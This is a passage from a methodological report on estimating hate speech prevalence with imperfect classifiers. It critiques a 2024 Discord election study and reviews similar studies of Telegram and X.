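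Another approach estimates only the ratio of prevalence between two groups. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, show that this is possible even when recall is unknown and differs between the groups. They applied the method to news comments and found the highest rates of toxicity in comments that mention transgender, Black, Muslim or gay people. But the method assumes no false positives, which is far from true when most flags are wrong. It also assumes that identical texts are equally likely to be hateful in every group, which is not true of reclaimed slurs.

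### Combining hand labels with machine labels

If people can label a random sample from every group and period, researchers can use those labels to measure the classifier's average error and subtract it. They then don't have to assume that anything stayed stable.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method, known as PPI. For prevalence, the estimate is

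flagged share of the whole collection − (flagged share of the labelled sample − hateful share of the labelled sample).

Suppose the classifier flags 2.35% of a collection. In a random sample of 2,000 messages, it flags 47 (2.35%), but people find only 10 hateful (0.5%). The classifier therefore overestimates prevalence in the sample by 1.85 points, and subtracting this from the 2.35% flagged in the whole collection gives an estimate of 0.5%. This correction makes no assumption about the kind of errors the classifier makes, but it requires the labelled messages to come from the same population as the rest, so a sample from June can't correct an estimate for August.

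PPI can make the estimate worse when most flags are false alarms. Suppose the sample happens to contain 55 flagged messages (2.75%) and 11 hateful ones (0.55%). The hand labels alone would give 0.55%, close to the truth. PPI starts from the 2.35% flagged among all messages and gives 2.35 − (2.75 − 0.55) = 0.15%. This is too low because PPI treats the sample's extra flags as extra hateful messages, when most of them are harmless.

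Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight λ:

estimate = hateful share of the sample + λ × (flagged share of the collection − flagged share of the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the hand labels. The best weight here is about 0.15, which gives an estimate of 0.55 + 0.15 × (2.35 − 2.75) = 0.49%. In practice, researchers also have to estimate λ from the hand labels.

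Design-based supervised learning (DSL), from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows some messages to have a higher chance of selection than others. That suits a validation sample that deliberately includes extra flagged messages. A model first predicts the human label from the machine label and other information, such as the server group. Each message then gets a corrected value:

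corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g),

where g is the predicted probability of hate, Y is the human label (1 or 0), π is the chance that the message had of selection for labelling, and R is 1 if people labelled it and 0 if not.

A message with a prediction of g = 0.10 and a 1 in 50 chance of being selected for labelling keeps the value 0.10 if it is not selected. A selected message gets 0.10 + 50 × 0.90 = 45.1 if it is hateful and 0.10 − 50 × 0.10 = −4.9 if it is harmless. These values make no sense for single messages, but the average is 0.02 × 45.1 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 1 for hateful messages and 0 for harmless ones. This holds even if the predictions are bad, because the corrections from labelled messages cancel the prediction error on average.

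DSL's main requirement is that researchers know every message's chance of being selected for labeling and that no chance is zero. If a team never labels messages with low scores, the method can't account for the hate in those messages. The collection must also be complete when the team draws the sample.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) groups PPI, DSL and several similar methods into one family. They all start with the machine's predictions and use human labels to correct for its errors, without making assumptions about those errors. However, they assume the human labels are correct, so if labellers are biased against one camp, the corrected estimate will be too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) relaxes this assumption by having an adjudicator review a random sample of the human labels.

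### When the hand labels alone are enough

These methods can't gain much from a classifier whose flags are mostly wrong. The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for estimates based on 2,000 hand labels and millions of messages classified with 72% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The three middle rows follow from Chen and colleagues' formulas. The 0.5% column is approximate because a random sample would contain only about ten hateful messages at that prevalence.

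| Method | 10% hateful | 0.5% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Random hand labels alone | ±1.3 | ±0.31 |
| Correction formula | ±1.2 | ±0.90 |
| PPI | ±0.94 | ±0.63 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±0.89 | ±0.29 |
| Hand labels split between flagged and unflagged messages | ±0.85 | ±0.20 |

PPI++ reduces the margin of error by about a third when 10% of messages are hateful, but by only about 5% when 0.5% are. In the 0.5% case, PPI and the correction formula do much worse than counting the hateful messages in the sample. Using the classifier to choose which messages people read gives the best result. The last row assumes the best division of labels, with about 370 of the 2,000 going to flagged messages in the 0.5% case. DSL can use a sample chosen this way because the team knows each message's chance of being selected.

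Egami and colleagues' tests also show that DSL helps only a little when the machine labels are poor. They estimated how common each label was in several sets of about 500 texts, using 100 hand labels and the labels of Flan-UL2, an older open language model. On a hate speech task with six categories, the model was right only 36% of the time. Estimates from its uncorrected labels had a typical error of 10.1 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the hand labels alone and 3.6 for DSL. On a misinformation task, where the model was right 78% of the time, DSL reduced the error from 5.0 to 4.3 points. Today's models would often be more accurate on such tasks, which would make the correction more useful.

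Very small samples are a problem too. In the original paper on PPI++, the proof that its intervals always improve on those from hand labels alone applies only to large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, with small samples of normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between machine and human labels is above 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of hand labels. That threshold is 0.2 with 27 labels and about 0.02 with 2,000. Hate labels aren't normally distributed, so this is a rough guide. If researchers estimate the weight and the prevalence from the same labels, the interval may also be too narrow. In one test with 20 labels, 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

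Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared PPI and DSL on four datasets in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* and found both unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Above that number, DSL was usually more accurate than PPI, and both usually beat the expert labels alone. On one dataset, though, DSL did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why. A team that uses DSL should therefore also report the estimate from the expert labels alone.

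Wu and Resnick see little use for a ready-made classifier when a study needs a single estimate from one dataset, except to select messages for labelling when hate is rare. A classifier is more useful when a study needs estimates for many weeks and people can't label messages from all of them, but those estimates then depend on one of the stability assumptions.

### Errors in regressions

Besides calculating totals, election studies often use regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. For example, a researcher might ask whether messages in one camp became more hateful after a debate, allowing for channel and time of day.

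If the classifier makes errors at the same rates everywhere, a simple comparison between two camps comes out too small. Subtracting the formula for one camp from the formula for the other gives

q_A − q_B = (r − f) × (p_A − p_B).

With a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate near zero, the gap between flagged shares is only about 70% of the true gap. When the error rates differ, classification errors can also create a false effect, although researchers sometimes conclude that they can only hide a real one. In the sexism example, a regression on the flags would show a rise of 0.2 percentage points that never happened. With 250,000 messages in each month, this false rise would be about ten times its standard error, so a significance test would not catch it.

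TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found a spurious effect of this kind in real data. They compared Perspective's toxicity labels with human ones on 448,000 news comments. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it tended to wrongly flag comments in which people disclosed their race or ethnicity. In a regression using its labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, after controlling for such disclosures. This relationship was not detectable when they used the human labels.

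Reporting precision and recall doesn't correct this bias. Of 48 studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported such measures, but only one corrected its results for its classifier's errors.

A correction called maximum likelihood adjustment fits two models together, one for the question of interest and one for how the classifier's errors depend on the true label and on other factors, such as camp and month. The hand labels show how the errors behave, and for each unlabelled message the calculation includes both possible true labels, weighted by how likely each is. In simulations, it was the only one of four methods that approached the right answer in every scenario. But the researcher has to specify the error model correctly. If false alarms rose in only one camp and the error model has the same rise in both, some of the bias will remain.

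The adjustment also needs a lot of data when errors in the outcome are related to one of the factors, as they would be if the false alarm rate differed between camps. In that simulation, it did much better than the hand labels alone only when the dataset was large. TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to analyse a hand-labelled sample before they build or validate a classifier. If the sample is enough to answer the question, they don't need the classifier. Otherwise, they can reuse the labels to correct the classifier's errors.

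## Comparing political groups over a campaign: the 2024 Discord study

Researchers who compare political camps have to decide which camp each server belongs to, when each period starts and ends, and whether to count messages or people. These decisions can change the result even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Buzelin and colleagues had to make all of them in their study of Discord during the 2024 US presidential election, and they published their data, so others can test how different decisions would change the results.

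### How the study worked

Discord lists public servers in a directory called Discovery. Buzelin and colleagues scraped names, descriptions and invitation links from it and kept servers that matched election terms such as "Trump", "Kamala" or "MAGA". They narrowed these 302 servers to 81 English-speaking ones about politics. In mid-November 2024 they downloaded the public messages that people and bots posted there between January 1 and November 12.

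Three reviewers then sorted the servers by their names and descriptions. They labeled servers that referred to MAGA, conservatism or Trump as Republican-aligned, and those that referred to progressives, liberals, socialists, Biden or Harris as Democratic-aligned. They labeled servers that stated no politics or were open to all sides as unaligned. The reviewers agreed well (Fleiss' kappa 0.82) and settled disagreements by majority vote.

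| | Democratic-aligned | Republican-aligned | Unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 9 | 7 | 65 |
| Users | 10,149 | 4,255 | 71,686 |
| User messages | 520,614 | 555,750 | 31,603,712 |
| Messages per user | 51 | 131 | 441 |
| User messages per server | 58,000 | 79,000 | 486,000 |
| Bots' share of all messages | 8% | 12% | 6% |

The paper's text gives different totals from the table that these figures come from. The text gives 33.4 million messages, including 1.9 million from 633 bots. The table gives 32.7 million from users and 2.2 million from 675 bots, or 34.9 million in total. The difference of 1.5 million is less than 5% of the collection, but it is more than the 1.2 million messages on all 16 partisan servers combined. Anyone who recalculates the results should first find out which servers the extra messages come from.

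Buzelin and colleagues divided the year into three periods: Biden against Trump (January 1 to July 21), Harris against Trump (July 21 to September 20), and voting (after September 20). They ran the seven-class Cardiff model on the messages and compared the shares of messages it flagged by period and by week.

### What it found

The classifier flagged more hate on Republican-aligned and unaligned servers than on Democratic-aligned ones. On the unaligned servers, every class of hate stayed high all year. Racism and sexism were consistently more common on Republican-aligned servers than on Democratic-aligned ones, where hate based on sexual orientation was especially rare.

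Sexism rose on the Republican-aligned servers after Harris entered the race and stayed high until the voting period. It also rose on the Democratic-aligned servers, though by less. Racism instead declined slightly over the year. The highest share for any class was 0.55%, for sexism in the Harris–Trump period.

Word counts provide some support for the difference between the camps without relying on a classifier. Buzelin and colleagues calculated a "valence" for each word:

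V = (a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the word's share of all words on Republican-aligned servers and b is its share on Democratic-aligned ones. V is 1 for a word that appears only on Republican-aligned servers and −1 for one that appears only on Democratic-aligned servers. "R*tarded" had a valence above 0.66 in the Harris–Trump period, so it was at least 4.8 times as common on the Republican-aligned servers, relative to the amount of text, and possibly much more. No insult was among the 100 most frequent words at the Democratic end of the scale. However, members may use the word for a bad argument without attacking disabled people, and coarser language also gives a classifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

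### How many messages 0.55% is

Neither the preprint nor the abstract in the conference proceedings, ACM's *Websci '25* (2025), gives an accuracy figure for the classifier on Discord messages. However, the classifier flagged only 0.55% of the messages for sexism, so its false-positive rate for sexism can't have been much above that, even if every flag was wrong.

A flagged share of 0.55% is low, but the classifier's precision could still be high or low. Suppose that its recall was 70%. If 0.1% of all messages were sexist, it correctly flagged 0.07% of all messages, and its precision was 13%. If 0.7% were sexist, it correctly flagged 0.49%, and its precision was 89%.

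The percentage represents few messages. The calculations here assume that the 0.55% belongs to the Republican-aligned servers, where Buzelin and colleagues describe the clearest rise. Those servers had about 12,000 user messages a week, so 0.55% is fewer than 70 a week, or under ten per server. One member posting ten flagged messages a day could account for all of them. If members posted at a steady rate all year, the share comes to about 600 messages over the whole Harris–Trump period.

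### What the alignment labels mean

The reviewers labelled each server from its description, which may not match how its members vote. The kappa of 0.82 measures only how closely the reviewers agreed with each other.

The most typical words suggest that the politics of several servers differed from those of either party. On the Democratic-aligned servers, these words included "comrade" and "Lenin", and members often linked to marxists.org. On the Republican-aligned servers, they included "libertarian" and "anarchy", and members linked to the Mises Institute, which promotes libertarian economics, and to two Argentine news outlets. Some of the "Democratic" members may be socialists who dislike the Democratic Party, and some of the "Republican" ones may be libertarians or live outside the United States. Researchers could repeat the comparison using only servers that name a party or a candidate,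 although few of the 16 might remain.

Some people also write on the other side's servers. The three groups' user counts add up to 2,479 more than the total number of users, so up to 2,479 people posted in more than one group. If a Trump supporter visits a Democratic-aligned server to insult women, the messages count towards the Democratic-aligned total. Assigning each person to the group where they post most would correct some of this. Many political servers also let members display a role such as "conservative" or "socialist", which would be better evidence of a person's politics than the server's name. However, roles aren't among the metadata the paper lists.

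### Choosing periods and denominators

Starting a new period on July 21 makes sense because Biden's withdrawal fixed the date and the researchers couldn't choose it to suit the data. But the three periods last about 29, 9 and 8 weeks. A two-week burst of sexism raises an eight-week average far more than a 29-week average, so the shorter periods are more likely to have extreme values. The last period also runs a week past election day, so any hostility in the aftermath, such as taunts of "your body, my choice" at women, counts as part of the voting period. Weekly figures avoid both problems, but each week contains few flagged messages.

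The denominator is the total that researchers divide the flagged messages by. Each choice answers a different question:

| Denominator | Question | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages | How often does a reader come across hate? | Off-topic chat lowers the share |
| Political messages | How hateful is the political talk? | A second classifier has to find them, with its own errors |
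| Messages that mention women | How do members talk about women? | Attacks that say only "she" may drop out |
| Users | How many people post hate? | Active users have more chances to be flagged |

Off-topic chat may skew the comparison between camps. Letterboxd, a site for film reviews, was among the most shared sites on the Democratic-aligned servers in all three periods. Suppose 0.5% of each camp's political messages are hateful and none of its other messages are. If 60% of one camp's messages are political and 30% of the other's, the hateful shares of all messages are 0.30% and 0.15%, so the first camp looks twice as hateful only because more of its chat is political.

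Researchers should also leave messages without text out of the denominator, or a server whose members post many pictures will seem more peaceful.

### Counting messages or people

A message-weighted rate divides all flagged messages by all messages. A user-weighted rate calculates each person's flagged share first and then takes the average:

user-weighted rate = (1 / U) × Σᵤ hᵤ / mᵤ,

where U is the number of users, and hᵤ and mᵤ are the numbers of flagged messages and of all messages from user u.

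Suppose a server has 100 members. One posts 1,000 messages, of which 50 are flagged. The other 99 post 50 messages each, and 10 of those 4,950 messages are flagged. The message-weighted rate is 60 / 5,950, or 1.0%. The user-weighted rate is (0.05 + 10 × 0.02) / 100, or 0.25%. The first rate describes what people read on the server, and the second describes its typical member. A person who posted only once has a flagged share of either 0 or 100%, so user-weighted rates are more stable if researchers set a minimum number of messages per user, such as 20.

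Weighting by user instead of by comment can raise or lower the measured rate. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) analysed nearly 500 million comments and found that the most active users were the most toxic as a group on Reddit, while the least active were the most toxic on Wikipedia. Weighting by user would therefore tend to lower the rate on Reddit and raise it on Wikipedia.

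A simpler measure is the share of users with at least one flagged message, but it depends heavily on the threshold. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, reanalysed Perspective scores for Reddit comments from 18 months. They found that 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment at a threshold of 0.9, 13.9% at 0.8 and 33.1% at 0.5. The choice of threshold may partly explain why *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), which used a toxicity threshold of 0.8 on Twitter, concludes that a significant fraction of users post at least some toxic content.

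People who write more are also more likely to be counted as hateful, because one flagged message is enough. The 3.1% of Reddit accounts in Lee and colleagues' analysis produced 33.3% of all content, including harmless comments. On Discord, users wrote an average of 131 messages on the Republican-aligned servers and 51 on the Democratic-aligned ones. If every message had the same 0.3% chance of being flagged, 33% of people who wrote 131 messages would have at least one flag, compared with 14% of those who wrote 51. The Republican-aligned servers would then seem to have more than twice the share of hateful members. Drawing the same number of messages from each person before counting solves this problem.

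Buzelin and colleagues report the share of messages that were flagged. Users on the Republican-aligned servers wrote far more messages each, so a comparison that gave each user equal weight might look quite different.

### Resampling users and servers

The paper's text calls the Republican-aligned servers "significantly more toxic" but gives no margin of error or significance test. The usual formula would make the margin too small because it treats messages as independent. If messages were independent, a week with 67 flagged messages would have a 95% range of about 51 to 83. If the flagged messages came in batches of five, each from one person in one argument, the range would be about 31 to 103.

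An author-level bootstrap takes this clustering into account:

1. Draw authors at random until there are as many as in the original group. The same author can be drawn more than once, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the messages of every author drawn.
3. Recalculate the flagged share.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

*Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026) used 10,000 such draws to compare two Telegram chats from that year's Italian student protests. In one chat, 12.1% of authors had posted at least one message that the classifier flagged as promoting violence or hate (95% interval 9.6% to 14.7%), compared with 1.7% (0.6% to 3.0%) in the other. Resampling by author widened the interval for the first chat's flagged share of messages, and leaving out its most prolific authors lowered the share,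 but a large gap remained. A few prolific authors therefore can't explain the difference between the two chats, though they could still explain the difference between the Discord groups.

Messages on the same server also share moderators, running jokes and favourite topics, so a study of camps should resample whole servers too. With seven Republican-aligned servers, any given server would be missing from about a third of the bootstrap draws. If most of the sexism came from one server, the results would vary widely from draw to draw, as they should. However, seven servers are too few for a reliable interval, and the bootstrap interval will often be too narrow.

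With so few servers, it may be better to look at each one separately. If every server were equally likely to go up or down after July 21, all seven would go up 1 time in 128, and at least six would 1 time in 16. A rise on all seven would be fairly strong evidence that something changed across the group, though more false alarms could also cause it.

A permutation test can check the gap between the camps. It recalculates the gap for each of the 11,440 ways to choose seven of the 16 servers and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real gap. If that happens in 20% of cases, an arbitrary split of the servers would often produce a gap that large. It's also worth repeating the comparison with each server left out in turn.

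### Bots

The paper doesn't say whether bot messages went through the classifier. If they did and none were flagged, they would have lowered the flagged share by 12% of its value on the Republican-aligned servers and by 8% on the Democratic-aligned ones. The measured gap between the camps would then be slightly too small.

Bots whose messages are flagged could be a bigger problem. An automatic reminder such as "Do not call women b*tches in this channel", posted ten times a day for the 62 days of the Harris–Trump period, would produce 620 messages, more than the roughly 600 that produced the peak in sexism.

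Discord marks official bots, so researchers can remove them easily. Removing exact duplicates from the flagged messages would also catch scripted messages from ordinary accounts, but it would remove insults that several members really did repeat. Some bots repost what people have written elsewhere, so excluding all bots can also remove human speech. A careful researcher would report the result with and without bots.

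### Deleted messages and changing servers

Buzelin and colleagues downloaded the whole year's messages in November, after moderators and members had deleted some. They had had ten months to delete messages from January, but only a few weeks to delete those from late October. Suppose 0.5% of messages posted each month are hateful. If 40% of January's hateful messages and 10% of October's are deleted before the download, the hateful share in the archive rises from 0.30% to 0.45%.

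This probably doesn't explain the rise in sexism. Moderators usually delete messages soon after they appear, and slow deletion would produce a gradual slope instead of a rise in late July. Slow deletion would also have affected racism, which didn't increase.

Deletion is a more serious problem for the comparison between camps. A server with strict moderators loses more of its hateful messages, and some of the deletion is automatic. Perlo and colleagues found many Telegram groups with bots that never post and only collect statistics or moderate. To measure the loss, researchers would have to save messages as they appear and check a few weeks later which ones have been deleted. They can't do that for 2024, but they could compare the servers' written rules, or see whether the camps still differ among servers with similar rules.

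The set of servers can change too. Servers that closed, or that Discord banned, before November are missing from the collection, and these may have been among the most hateful. Servers that opened during the campaign contribute only to the later periods. Even with the same servers throughout, the balance between them can change, as in this invented example of two servers in one group:

| | June: messages | June: flagged | August: messages | August: flagged |
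|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server X | 8,000 | 16 (0.2%) | 8,000 | 16 (0.2%) |
| Server Y | 2,000 | 16 (0.8%) | 8,000 | 64 (0.8%) |
| Group | 10,000 | 32 (0.32%) | 16,000 | 80 (0.50%) |

The group's flagged share rises by more than half even though neither server has changed. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the changes within each server, using only servers active in both periods. The Italian study made a similar check and found that the gap between its two chats didn't come from days when only one of them was active.

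Unaligned servers are especially prone to this problem because a few very large ones may determine the group's result. They average almost half a million messages each, nearly as many as all seven Republican-aligned servers together. Buzelin and colleagues suggest that unaligned servers have more hate because people with opposing views meet there. Another possibility is that large, general servers attract more banter and swearing. Studying people who post in more than one group could help separate the two explanations. If the same person writes more hateful messages on unaligned servers than on partisan ones, the setting seems to matter.

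### Why sexism rose after July 21

Buzelin and colleagues connect the rise in sexism to Harris's candidacy. The timing fits, and it would be surprising if the first woman of colour to lead a major party's ticket had attracted no new sexist abuse. But several other things could have raised the flagged share at the same time, and each would leave a different pattern in the data:

| Explanation | What researchers would find |
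|---|---|
| Members grew more hostile to women | People reading messages that mention women find a larger share of attacks than before |
| Members talked about women more, with the same hostility | Mentions rise, but the share that are attacks stays the same |
| The classifier raised more false alarms | Its precision for sexism falls after July 21 |
| A few people posted much more abuse | The rise disappears without the most frequently flagged authors |
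| Hostile newcomers joined | Members who posted both before and after July 21 show no rise |
| Chance | The same calculation finds equally large rises around many other dates |

More than one of these explanations can be true. The second would still mean more sexist messages, but the third could make sexist messages appear to rise when they had not, as in the earlier calculation of a false trend.

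The smaller rise on the Democratic-aligned servers suggests that the change of topic contributed to the increase. Members there had less reason to attack Harris, though they had more reason to quote and condemn attacks on her. Within days of Biden's withdrawal, an old remark about "childless cat ladies" by Trump's running mate, JD Vance, was in the news, and people on both sides repeated it. Reading the flagged messages would show how many were quotations.

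Researchers can use the Democratic-aligned servers as a comparison group in a difference-in-differences calculation. If the flagged share for sexism rises from 0.35% to 0.55% in one camp and from 0.20% to 0.28% in the other, the first camp's extra rise is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 percentage points. This subtraction removes the effect of the new topic only if the topic would have added the same amount to both shares. If it multiplied them by the same factor instead, the relevant comparison is between rises of 57% and 40%, which is a less striking difference. The calculation also can't remove an increase in false alarms that occurred in only one camp.

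Buzelin and colleagues also trained a separate word-embedding model for each camp and period. These models represent each word by the words that appear near it. After Harris entered the race, "diversity" moved closer to negative words in both camps, and the researchers relate this shift to the rise in sexism. But such models don't show who holds an opinion. If Democratic-aligned members complained that opponents were belittling Harris as a "diversity" candidate, the word would also move towards negative ones.

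### Why racism stayed flat

Harris is Black and Indian American, so it is puzzling that her candidacy would bring more sexism but not more racism. Buzelin and colleagues suggest that sexism may play a larger role in politics than people have understood, but they call their findings preliminary.

The classifier could have produced the same contrast. It gives each message only one label, so a message that insults Harris as a Black woman may count only as sexism. Its training examples of racism were also mainly tweets attacking East Asians and immigrants, so it could miss racist abuse of a Black and Indian American politician. Labelling messages about Harris by hand, and allowing a message to count as both racist and sexist, would test this.

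An event that should have increased racism would provide another test. In September 2024, Trump and others spread the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Attacks on immigrants count as racism under the Cardiff scheme. Researchers could collect that month's messages about Haitians or Springfield, have people label them, and count how many of the attacks the classifier recognized. If it missed most of them, the flat line for racism would be poor evidence that members wrote no more of it than before.

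### The peaks in May and September

Sexism also rose in both camps from the second week of May to the first week of June. Buzelin and colleagues suggest a link to a congressional hearing on May 16, where Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene mocked Democrat Jasmine Crockett's false eyelashes and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez objected.

The dates fit poorly, because by most ways of counting the second week of May had ended before the hearing took place. Other events fit at least as well. Stormy Daniels, the adult-film actress at the centre of Trump's criminal trial in New York, testified on May 7 and 9. On May 11 the football player Harrison Butker gave a widely discussed speech that praised homemaking to women graduates. Each could have prompted sexist insults, or harmless talk that the classifier misclassified as sexist insults.

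Daily counts would help, because a rise caused by the hearing can't begin before May 16. Researchers could also search the flagged messages for "Greene", "Crockett", "eyelashes", "Stormy" and "Butker". If hardly any messages mention the hearing, it is unlikely to be the main cause, although people could argue about it for days without naming anyone.

The third peak was in religious hate on unaligned servers in early September. Buzelin and colleagues hypothesize that the Israel-Palestine conflict caused it. The conflict had continued all year, so it doesn't by itself explain a peak in one week. A specific event might, such as Israel's announcement on September 1 that it had recovered the bodies of six hostages from Gaza.

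"Israel" and "Palestine" were more typical of Democratic-aligned servers than of Republican-aligned ones in at least one period. If news from Gaza generally led to more flags for religion, these flags should have increased somewhat on the Democratic-aligned servers too, unless members there agreed with each other too much to argue. The paper describes the surge only for unaligned servers. The surge could also have come from a single large server with a debate about religion, and the Cardiff model's developers reported their lowest score for the religion class. Counting the flags by server and reading a few hundred of them would probably show what caused the surge.

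With this many weekly figures, some peaks will appear by chance. Three server groups, six hate classes and about 45 weeks make roughly 800 combinations. If each had a 5% chance of looking unusual, about 40 would look unusual even if nothing had happened. An election year also has a newsworthy event almost every week, so anyone who starts with a peak can find an event to match it.

The analysis is more convincing if researchers list the events and their expected effects before looking at the data. They can then run a placebo test for a listed event, such as Biden's withdrawal on July 21. They compare the four weeks before that date with the four weeks after, and repeat the calculation for every other possible date. A 45-week series has 38 possible dates. If the rise is as large at six of them, the July rise isn't unusual.

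### Re-checking the study

Buzelin and colleagues describe their study as the first in-depth political analysis of Discord. Three people checked the alignment labels. The researchers offered their explanations for the May and September peaks as hypotheses, and acknowledged that their sample excluded private servers and political talk on other public servers. They published the anonymized messages in a separate file for each server, so others can repeat the comparison server by server. If each author's pseudonym is consistent, others can also resample by author.

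So few messages were flagged that the main claim could be checked by hand. At 30 seconds per message, two people could each read all of the roughly 600 messages behind the sexism peak in about five hours. They would learn how many were sexist, how many people wrote them, and how many mentioned Harris. Doing the same for the weeks before July 21 and for the Democratic-aligned servers would show whether the rise consists mostly of false alarms. Finding sexism that the classifier missed would still require reading a sample of unflagged messages.

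A non-political comparison group would also help. The much larger collection by Aquino and colleagues, an overlapping team, could provide one, since it covers about a tenth of the public servers listed in Discovery. If flags for sexism also jumped in late July on servers about games or music, the cause was probably something broader than partisan hostility, such as a topic everybody was discussing.

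Access to that larger collection is less certain. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*, Discord said that scraping its service without written consent breaks its terms and that it was investigating. Researchers should check the current terms and their own ethics rules before using the data, since people can sometimes recognize a writer from a series of messages even without usernames.

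## What other election studies measured and found

Published figures for hostility in political posts range from under 1% to 32%. They come from academic papers, campaign groups and a company that sells a comment filter, and each counted something different, so percentages from different studies can rarely be compared. Differences within a study, such as between women and men who stood for the same parliament, are often more informative.

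### Telegram in Italy and Austria

Alvisi, Tardelli and Tesconi (2025), in *Mapping the Italian Telegram Ecosystem*, collected 186 million messages from public Italian chats. The messages date from 2023, a year without a national election, so they show Telegram use between campaigns. Alvisi and colleagues grouped chats that forwarded messages to each other into 15 communities and had GPT-4o judge each chat's politics from its name, description and a sample of messages. Three communities were mainly political. One shared alternative news and was mostly far-right, another was mostly far-left activists, and the third followed the wars in Ukraine and Israel and had chats from both extremes.

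All three had less toxicity than the average chat, according to Perspective with a threshold of 0.7. The communities for gaming, sports news, adult content and general entertainment had more. Toxicity on Italian Telegram was therefore not confined to the political fringe. The far-right chats may still have contained a lot of hate, because Perspective gives low scores to hostility expressed in polite words.

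Alvisi and colleagues also tested whether a few chats accounted for most of a community's toxicity. They used the Gini index, which is 0 if every chat has the same toxic share and close to 1 if a single chat has nearly all the toxicity. The index was lower in more toxic communities (correlation −0.87), so their toxicity was spread more evenly across chats. Alvisi and colleagues conclude that toxic behaviour becomes normal in such communities.

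Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because the Gini index tends to be higher when toxic messages are rare, even if every chat is equally prone to them. Suppose ten chats have 100 messages each, and every message has the same chance of being toxic. If that chance is 0.5%, about five messages will be toxic, so at least five chats will have none and the index will be 0.5 or more. If the chance is 20%, each chat will have about 20 toxic messages and the index will be close to 0.1. The effect is weaker in large chats, but the collection included some with as few as ten messages.

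Alvisi and colleagues had a language model name the group attacked in each message with a high identity attack score. They don't report checking its answers. In most communities, 85% to 93% of the attacks on an ethnic group targeted Black people, and 57% to 85% of the attacks on a religion targeted Jews. Because these are shares of different totals, they don't show whether Black people received more abuse than Jews.

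In *From Fringe to Frontline*, Pernsteiner and Rabitsch analysed 9,313 posts and comments made in 27 Telegram channels between September 1 and October 15, 2024. Austria held an election that September, and the far-right Freedom Party won the most seats. The researchers chose influential channels that Austrian authorities and civil society groups had already linked to disinformation and hate speech, so their results can't show how hateful Austrian political chat was in general, or whether the right was more hateful than the left.

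They report the average probability that a channel's posts were toxic, hateful or extremist, instead of the share that their classifiers flagged. Very different channels can have the same average. If every post in one channel scores 0.2, and in another a fifth of the posts score 1 and the rest 0, both average 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier would flag no posts in the first channel and 20% in the second.

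Average scores were highest for toxicity, followed by hate speech and then extremism. This order is meaningful only if the three classifiers are equally well calibrated, and Pernsteiner and Rabitsch acknowledge that precision and recall for hate speech and extremism were lower on test data. Comparing channels on a single score is safer. The channel of AUF1, a far-right broadcaster, had the highest average toxicity score but was not among the top ten for hate speech, so its rank depends on which of the two is measured.

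### Posts on X during the 2024 US campaign

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, examined 726,566 original posts on X from October 21 to November 24, 2024. They left out replies, where people often attack each other directly. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 15.2% of the posts as toxic, meaning for at least one kind of harm. It flagged 11.8% of all posts for harassment, 4.5% for violence and 1.8% for hate.

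Language models assigned each post an issue and a political leaning. The table gives the percentage of posts flagged as toxic. The first column of figures includes neutral posts, so it can be lower than both of the others.

| Issue | All posts | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 57.8 | 47.8 | 65.8 |
| Racial and gender inequality | 39.2 | 38.9 | 47.4 |
| Immigration | 29.2 | 18.5 | 36.8 |
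| Abortion | 24.2 | 17.5 | 34.0 |
| Foreign policy | 21.0 | 27.4 | 28.7 |
| Health care and welfare | 8.0 | 11.7 | 13.7 |
| Economy | 5.6 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Climate change | 5.2 | 4.9 | 12.1 |

Violent crime comes first, but a post that reports a murder can trigger the violence category without being hostile to anyone. The scores support this suspicion, as toxic posts about crime averaged 0.55, compared with 0.69 for those about racial and gender inequality. Cao and colleagues warn that the service may not separate descriptions of violence from attacks on people. The same problem could explain part of the gap on immigration, if right-leaning posts more often described crimes by immigrants.

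Overall, the service flagged 18.9% of left-leaning posts and 21.4% of right-leaning ones. The right's higher rate doesn't seem to come from writing more about heated issues. Cao and colleagues give both sides' rates for nine issues, the eight in the table and democracy (12.8% on the left, 15.3% on the right). If each side had written about these issues in the same proportions as the whole collection, the rates would have been 17.7% on the left and 21.4% on the right.

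Only 4.0% of neutral posts were flagged, but this figure is low partly because the language model inferred each post's leaning from the post itself. An insult to Harris suggests that a post leans right and also counts as harassment, while a harmless post by the same person about polling station hours counts as neutral. Partisans' harmless posts therefore tend to drop out of the partisan total. The Discord study kept such posts in the total because it assigned alignment by server.

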